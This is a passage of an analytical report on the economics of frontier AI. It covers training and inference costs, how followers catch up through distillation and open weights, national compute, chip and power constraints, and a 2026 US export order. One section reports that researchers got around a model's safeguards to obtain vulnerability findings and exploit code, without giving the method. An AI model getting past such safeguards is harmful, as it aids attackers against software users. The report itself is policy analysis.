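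The lead does change. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI also rose, from about 26% in 2025 to about 43% in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic earned about $4.7 billion and OpenAI was earning at a rate of roughly $6.3 billion a quarter. But both companies were already at the frontier in 2024, so this shift is evidence that existing leaders compete, not that other developers can join them.

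No comparable figures exist for the whole market, partly because Google sells its models together with other products. Revenue shares for OpenAI and Anthropic alone can't show whether concentration at the frontier has risen or fallen.

Some weaker developers have given up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for these deals was that the companies recognised that rising investment would leave room for fewer developers. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) also finds that large incumbents frequently acquire AI start-ups. But a founder may sell simply because the offer is good, so an acquisition alone doesn't prove that the company could not have survived.

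### Do high inference costs leave room for smaller firms?

If serving customers made up nearly all of a developer's costs, a small company would have almost the same average cost as a large one. Ord's suggestion that a shift towards inference could help smaller companies relies on this reasoning. Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument using figures for OpenAI. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, compared with around $5 billion for inference and more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, and conclude that fixed costs of this size don't keep competitors out.

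But $1 billion is a speculative figure for one model, and a small part of the roughly $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development that year. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mainly to investment in research and growth, but for a frontier developer that research is a recurring fixed cost.

The size of the fixed cost matters a lot to small firms. The table compares a leader with a rival that has the same research budget but a tenth of the users. It includes only compute costs and assumes that both firms pay the same amount to serve each user.

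| Basis for the leader's spending | Research per $1 of serving | Leader's total cost per $1 of serving | Rival's total cost per $1 of serving | Rival's cost relative to leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI | $0.20 | $1.20 | $3 | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $11 | 5.5 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (upper limit) | $2.70 | $3.70 | $28 | 7.6 times |

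Even on Goldstein and Salib's figures, the smaller company's average cost is two and a half times the larger company's. Growth in inference may not narrow the gap, because a developer with more users has more reason to spend on training that makes each answer cheaper. This is Sutton's mechanism again, except that developers spend to cut costs instead of to raise quality.

The assumption that both companies pay the same to serve each user also favours the smaller one. The OECD lists economies of scale in inference as well as in training. Batching requests is one source, although the disadvantage falls mainly on companies too small to keep a large model's servers busy. Long-term contracts for capacity are cheaper than short-term ones, but a mid-sized company without reliable revenue will struggle to get them. Marciniak notes that cloud owners can also reserve scarce chips for themselves. Still,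 being able to rent capacity lowers the barrier for companies that could never build their own data centres.

The same contracts could make a price war worse, because a developer with idle chips can serve another customer for little more than the price of the electricity. If that added cost is a twentieth of the hypothetical developer's $50 serving cost, two developers with spare capacity could push the price down to $2.50. At that price, they would recover neither their training costs nor most of their serving costs.

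The weaker developer also might not leave the market, because it would still owe the contract payments if it stopped selling. Any price above the cost of electricity would therefore reduce its losses. Too many developers could stay in the market for years, until their contracts ended or their investors stopped funding them.

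## How cheaply can a latecomer catch up?

A company that can't afford to build the best model can try to match last year's. A follower, meaning a developer that aims to stay a steady distance behind the frontier, pays much less for each model than the leader did. But it must build a new model whenever the frontier moves, and its customers can always get a better one elsewhere by paying more.

### Why last year's model costs less to build

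Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same quality with less computation, and chips keep getting cheaper. Suppose a leader's final training run costs $1 billion, and better algorithms halve the compute needed to match it every eight months. Suppose also that the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, as *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* assumes in its base case. Then

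cost after t months = $1 billion × 0.5^(t/8) × 0.75^(t/12)

The last column of the table assumes that the leader's own runs double in cost each year.

| Months behind the leader | Compute needed | Cost of matching the $1 billion model | Share of what the leader now spends on a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 71% | $642 million | 51% |
| 8 | 50% | $413 million | 26% |
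| 12 | 35% | $265 million | 13% |
| 24 | 13% | $70 million | 2% |

A follower that stays a year behind spends about an eighth as much on each run as the leader. That share stays the same, so the follower's spending also doubles every year. Staying four months behind costs about half as much as leading.

The eight-month halving is the less certain assumption. It equals a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gain, with algorithms making open-weight models about three times cheaper to run each year, but the compute needed for training may fall at a different rate. If it took twelve months to halve, matching the leader's model after a year would cost $375 million instead of $265 million.

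Some followers have reduced training compute by far more. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. It scored slightly higher across a range of tests than xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and took roughly 86 times as much compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a little higher than either, with 11 times as much compute as K2.5. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, it would have fallen by less than half between the releases of Grok 4 and K2.5. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for both American models speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Moonshot may also have benefited from other companies' work, which isn't included in K2.5's compute figure.

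### Learning from the leaders

A follower that knows which ideas worked can skip some of the experiments that led to a leader's final training run. Denain and Wu list several ways to find out: reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, or training on its output. Just knowing that something is possible also helps researchers decide where to focus.

In the example, the leader's $1 billion run would be part of a research programme costing about $10.4 billion if final runs took the same share of the total as at OpenAI in 2024. A year later, the follower needs $265 million for its final run. Its whole programme would cost about $1.2 billion if it divided its research compute as MiniMax did, or about $2.2 billion if it divided it as Z.ai did.

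There is little evidence on how much experimentation followers avoid. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also drops to about Z.ai's level if its video models are excluded.

Latecomers can use published techniques and start from someone else's weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, attributes DeepSeek's low training cost to three techniques that were already publicly documented: using only some of the model's weights for each token, training with 8-bit numbers, and matching the amount of data to the size of the model. Many Chinese developers initially built on Meta's open-weight Llama model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

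A latecomer can learn unpublished methods by hiring researchers who have used them at the leading labs. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes this hiring as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". It is expensive, since senior researchers' pay runs to tens of millions of dollars each. Leicht also expects it to become less useful as the labs divide their staff into closed-off teams and AI systems take over more of the work.

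### Distillation

In distillation, a follower sends many questions or tasks to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. The leading model's developer may have spent heavily on reinforcement learning to find good ways of solving such problems. The follower can train on the solutions without paying for the failed attempts.

Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges taken from its Claude models. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers would cost $390,000 if each had 2,000 tokens, and only $3.9 million if each had 20,000. The follower still needs a capable base model and enough compute to train it on the answers.

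Distillation is hard to detect from the finished model. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. It is also unclear how much distillation contributes to a follower's success. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot took fewer exchanges than MiniMax, yet Moonshot later released one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

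### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are a convenient measure of how far followers lag, because followers make most of the leading ones and anyone can test them. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught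 up with an older leader if it scored higher than that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That standard is generous. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. By the stricter standard, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

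Even six months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, and the index can't include a model without enough public test results.

In cyber security, the gap appears to be wider.

| Ability | Open-weight models compared | Source | Lag |
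|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General | Best available, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| Cyber security | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber security | GLM-5.3, measured in October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on longer exercises. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. The later estimate for GLM-5.3 in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* doesn't show it narrowing further, although the two organisations used different tests.

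A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, two of those closed models had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 outperformed earlier open-weight models but remained well behind the leading closed ones. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap may be smaller for the versions customers normally use.

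### What followers earn

Latecomers have won a much larger share of use than of revenue. Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Yet China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

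Epoch AI put these firms' revenue at about $11 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to 张's summary of its report in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. The margins and valuations in the table are estimates by Rhodium Group, a research firm, reported in 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

| Developer | Annualised revenue | Gross margin | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
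|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | no estimate | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | no estimate | no estimate |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | no estimate | no estimate |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | no estimate | 50 |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 45% | 163 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | no estimate |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access, so they leave out some of the companies' other AI income. Estimates of DeepSeek's revenue also vary, and Rhodium puts it at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

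At these margins, Z.ai would have about $470 million a year left after its direct costs, and DeepSeek would have between $225 million and $450 million. Neither company's profits would cover the hypothetical follower's research programme, which costs at least $1.2 billion.

Open-weight models' low prices account for much of the difference between their use and their revenue. According to 李 (2026), in *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that these models' share of the tokens used by businesses rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. These shares imply that an average open-weight token used to cost about half as much as a closed one and now costs less than a fifth as much. Some of that change may come from customers moving to more expensive closed models.

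Chinese developers are raising their prices. In 2026, Z.ai raised its prices three times and MiniMax doubled its own. Z.ai also cut its inference cost per token by about 80% from the start of the year. Its gross margin on model access rose from slightly below zero in the first half of 2025 to 24.6% a year later. One researcher 李 interviewed cautioned that followers haven't yet shown they can keep these prices once chips become more plentiful and competition increases.

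### Who pays for open weights?

A developer that publishes its weights pays for training, but other companies can then compete with it to run the model. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and began selling the model on OpenRouter at a half-price promotional rate at the same time. A day later, 12 other companies were offering the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai processed 70% fewer tokens per day.

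According to 张, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. The rest goes to other companies that host the models and have no training costs to recover.

Moonshot has tried to make companies that host its Kimi K3 model pay for it. Its licence requires a company selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement if the company's annual revenue exceeds $20 million. Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from running K3. It may struggle to enforce the licence, because courts have not settled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

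For now, investors and the companies' other businesses cover much of the cost. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar developers raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in venture capital and other private funding in all of 2025. State-owned funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to 鞭牛士. Alibaba and ByteDance can also use models to bring in cloud customers and advertising revenue.

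The Chinese government may support open weights for their effect on manufacturing. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that free models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. The gains to those businesses wouldn't appear in the model developers' revenue.

### A projection of diverging costs

The *Memory Scarcity* paper, published in July 2026, projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of matching the previous frontier will fall from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. A frontier run would then cost between 3,600 and 7,400 times as much as matching the previous frontier, compared with about 40 times today.

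The projection assumes that the compute used for frontier training grows 2.5 times a year. In the cheaper case, memory prices return to normal from 2028 and the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, which gives

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 = about $18.5 billion

In the expensive case, a memory shortage lasts until 2030 and the cost of each operation falls by only 10% a year. The starting figure of $1.5 billion is higher than Poleg's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most expensive run so far.

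The $5 million figure depends on followers having free base models to which they can add reinforcement learning and distillation. It excludes the cost of training those base models. In the earlier example, the follower trained its own model, and its cost remained a fixed share of the leader's. The ratio between the two costs can grow a hundredfold only if other companies keep training more capable models and giving them away, and Moonshot's licence shows that at least one of them wants payment.

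### The case for following

For many purposes, a slightly older model is good enough and much cheaper. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese models as competitive with American ones in capability and far cheaper. European companies such as Siemens have been experimenting with them, according to BOFIT (2026). A government or company that holds a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the original developer decides, and can train it further on confidential data without sharing that data.

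Grogan goes further, arguing that expensive training no longer gives leaders a lasting advantage. As evidence, Grogan cites OpenAI's use of less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But developers have moved some of that effort into reinforcement learning and experiments, so less pre-training doesn't mean that frontier research has become cheap. Grogan also relies on DeepSeek's reported cost of less than $6 million, which covers only the final training of one model.

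Customers still pay a great deal for the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic earned 89% of the combined revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. So far, cheap copies have reduced the leaders' potential usage much more than their revenue.

### Can a follower copy a closed frontier?

Leicht thinks encouraging private followers is sensible economic policy, but following would fail as a national strategy. If the United States restricted access to the best models, followers could no longer distil them or study how they behave. If access stayed open, a country could buy the leaders' models and avoid the cost of training its own.

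Restrictions would make catching up more expensive, though perhaps not impossible. In the earlier example, a follower that learned nothing from the leader's algorithms and made no improvements of its own would benefit only from cheaper chips. Matching the leader's $1 billion model after a year would cost it $750 million instead of $265 million. In practice, it would still have published research, newly hired staff and its own discoveries to draw on.

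In the second half of his argument, Leicht assumes that a country knows in advance whether access will remain open. A domestic model that trails the frontier could insure against losing access, because a six-month-old model is better than none. Leicht replies that restricted access to the frontier would matter most where second place is of little use, such as in a military contest. The wider gap in cyber security supports him on that point, but an older model would lose less of its value for translation or routine office work.

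Open-weight models already provide some of this insurance without the cost of training. A country that distrusts Chinese developers, or expects them to stop publishing their weights, might still want its own follower. That follower would have to sell its models in competition with free ones, as Z.ai already does.

### Will leaders' own agents widen the gap?

Leicht also argues that leading developers will speed up their research more than followers will, because their best coding agents will be better than those available to followers. He notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival frontier models. OpenAI's researchers are using agents much more, but higher spending on agents doesn't show how much they speed up research.

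A lag measured in months could hide the effect. Suppose a follower starts six months behind, and agents then double the leader's pace of progress but raise the follower's by only half. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the follower makes 18 months' worth, so the gap doubles from 6 months' worth of progress to 12. But the leader made its last 12 months' worth in six months, so the follower is still six months behind by the calendar.

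The increase in the general lag from three to four months is therefore weak evidence either way. A better test would track the difference in capability, which averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index from January to May 2026, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If leaders' agents are pulling them ahead, this difference should grow even if the lag in months stays the same. It would still not include any lead a company has in models it uses internally but has not yet released.

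## Which countries and companies can reach the frontier alone?

A leading developer spends roughly $10 billion a year on research compute. A newcomer with that much money would still need chips, electricity and experienced researchers, and American companies control most of the world's AI chips.

### How much compute the leading companies use

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

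| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips, then checked the result by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill by plausible rental prices, and got a broadly similar number. The estimates for Google and Meta are much less certain, because their AI labs use only part of what the parent companies own. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its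 cloud business. Meta owned about 2.3 million and used many of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

Some owners also rent whole sites to rivals. SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running, and the five developers used about half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as image generation and robotics.

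A newcomer could in principle outbid some of those users, but OpenAI and Anthropic are already doing so. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. When Epoch AI published this in May 2026, hourly chip prices had already risen by about 30% that year, and outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of it.

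### How the countries compare

In October 2025, US firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, while China had 15% and Europe 5%, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* With a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, China would have 2.4 million and Europe 800,000. Two months later, OpenAI alone was using more than twice Europe's amount.

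Another estimate for China is lower. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, put Inner Mongolia's AI compute at about 17% of the national total in May 2026 and described it as roughly the size of Colossus 1. Those figures would give the whole country about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. A single company with all of China's chips could perhaps have matched one leading American developer, but ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many others share those chips.

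National totals also exclude chips that companies rent abroad. Chinese firms had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Adding these to Trivium's figure would raise the estimate of China's usable compute by more than half.

### Capital and Europe's gigafactories

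The European Union opened bidding on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training AI models (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU and its member states aim to provide more than €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of this was firm when bidding opened, and the sites will still depend on American chips (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026). An earlier plan called for five sites to be running by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips.

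Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical AI data centre at $38 billion a gigawatt. At that price, €30 billion would pay for somewhat less than one gigawatt, spread over seven sites. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, that capacity would provide about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI used in 2025. By comparison, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

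Europe's public supercomputers are smaller still. Germany's Jupiter, which ranks among the world's ten most powerful in the TOP500 list, has 24,000 GPUs. If each does the work of one H100 at 25% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, Jupiter could complete the training computation for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about 11 days. If experiments and other research took as large a share of compute as at Z.ai, the whole project would occupy the machine for about three months. Germany therefore already has enough compute to train a follower's model, if its scientists gave up the machine for that long. For a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, the final training run alone would take two years and eight months. France's planned counterpart, Alice Recoque, was due in 2026 but will now arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

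A large government could find the money more easily than the other inputs. The €10 billion in public funding that the EU hopes for would cover about a year of a leading developer's research compute. Even sustained spending doesn't guarantee reaching the frontier. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents for its AI lab at the end of 2025, and five months later Epoch AI still described it as spending heavily to catch up.

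### Power and China's data centres

The largest AI data centres now use as much electricity as San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Building more such sites in the United States may get harder because local opposition is growing. A survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months.

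China is adding electricity supply very quickly, and Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that this could help it narrow the gap in AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much it helps. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building and estimate how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

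One analysis of the Horinger site found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, three of them in operation. It estimated that the chips in use were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is therefore one of China's largest AI data centres, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have an eighth as much as Colossus 2.

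The three Horinger buildings use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 has 14 times as much compute but less than six times as much power. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 for Colossus 2. Plentiful electricity lets Huawei run less efficient chips but doesn't increase its chip supply.

Epoch AI also puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion. That is again about $38 billion per gigawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have applied a standard rate to the site's power, and the estimate is weak evidence of what Huawei paid.

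Larger Chinese sites are coming. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, that already has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. DeepSeek plans a site of about one gigawatt in the same area, and part of it may open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

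The Americans, however, are still expanding their computing capacity. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Horinger's buildings took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. At that growth rate, the record would rise elevenfold in that time, so a site designed to match today's record would open with less than a tenth of the new record's capacity.

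### Chips

China's shortage of computing power begins with chip production. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, fewer than Meta's AI lab was probably using three months earlier. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

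Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. But Nvidia also gets more computation out of each gigabyte, and that advantage will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will make for it in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

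Other countries can't count on Huawei as an alternative supplier either. It has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers want more than it can make, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3, according to Parekh, citing The Information. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

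The rule requires data centres to obtain a licence for advanced chips used to provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, as Parekh notes. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for capacity in Indonesia. An October forecast that Chinese firms would rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2027 now looks much too high.

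The same rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. A Brazilian firm or ministry that wants to build its own AI data centre with these chips now needs permission from the US government, even if it has enough money and electricity.

### Staff

Countries outside the United States and China look strongest in AI talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in these countries, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* But the count includes anyone born in Paris or Toronto who now works in San Francisco, so it is a better measure of how many researchers these countries might attract than of how many they have.

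Fewer researchers now move to the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a fall of 89% since 2017, including 80% in 2025 alone. By those figures, arrivals had dropped by less than half before 2025. The sharpest drop is therefore recent, and it doesn't bring back researchers who had already left their home countries.

Researchers also need chips to work with. A researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training because of the new American restrictions. A country that hires good researchers but has little compute may also lose them.

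### The June 2026 export-control directive

Countries without a frontier developer mostly buy access to American models over the internet, with open-weight models as a fallback. In June 2026, a US government order cut off their access to two of the best models for 18 days.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general customers and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

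The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order could cover foreigners inside the United States because US export law can treat giving them controlled technology there as an export.

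The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Some businesses that had built the new models into their daily work had to stop mid-task.

Anthropic complied but argued that the technique exposed only minor weaknesses, and that recalling models over such narrow flaws would halt nearly all new releases if the standard applied to every company. It later found in tests that several less capable models could do everything in Amazon's report. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. If those results are right, the order took a useful product from ordinary customers without keeping this ability from attackers. But most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the flaw as small. Just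 Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted shortly after the order that the government had not published it.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Customers worldwide could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, but only a set of American organisations initially regained access to Mythos 5.

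By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for its research.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who say this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against the use of a running model. Earlier controls had applied to chips and transfers of weights. The government published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

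The order lasted less than three weeks and affected Americans too, so it is weak evidence that the United States would cut off its allies for long. But it shows that the government can cut them off within hours and that the supplier cannot stop it. Next time, the supplier may be able to tell foreigners from Americans, in which case only foreigners would lose access.

### Running a model without being able to train one

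A country running Fable 5 under contract in its own data centre would still have lost the model in June, because Anthropic would have had to withdraw it there as well. To keep a model running, a country needs its own copy of the weights, the right to use them, and enough chips. These give it control over inference, but not the ability to replace the model when better ones appear.

| What the country has | After an order like June's | If the order lasts a year |
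|---|---|---|
| Chips, running a foreign company's closed model | Loses the model at once | Still has no access |
| Chips and its own copy of the weights | Keeps the model | Has a model that is a year older |
| Chips, weights and a frontier research programme | Keeps the model | Has trained a newer one |

Control over inference is much cheaper. The hypothetical 100-billion-weight model from the section on serving costs could serve 40,000 people from one eight-chip server if each generated a million tokens a month. A country with 10 million such users would need 250 servers, or 500 if demand in the busiest hour was twice the average. Those 500 servers would contain 4,000 H100s, a sixth as many GPUs as Jupiter has. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $70 million a year. A frontier model would need more chips because it is larger and because this calculation leaves out the work of reading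 prompts. If agents raised each person's use twentyfold, the country would need 80,000 chips, about Horinger's present capacity, at a cost of $1.4 billion a year.

Woodward and Rogoyski also think smaller states can control their data and how they run and govern AI models, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

Such a state would still rely on other countries for each new model, at present mostly on China, whose developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict later releases too, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The state would then fall further behind the frontier with every model it couldn't get.

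## Can computers in several countries train one model together?

A group of countries that wants its own model could build one large shared data centre or connect computers in several member states. Google has trained a leading model in several buildings at once, and volunteers have trained smaller ones over the internet. How well training across sites works depends mostly on the links between them and how many chips they have.

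### Why training usually happens in one place

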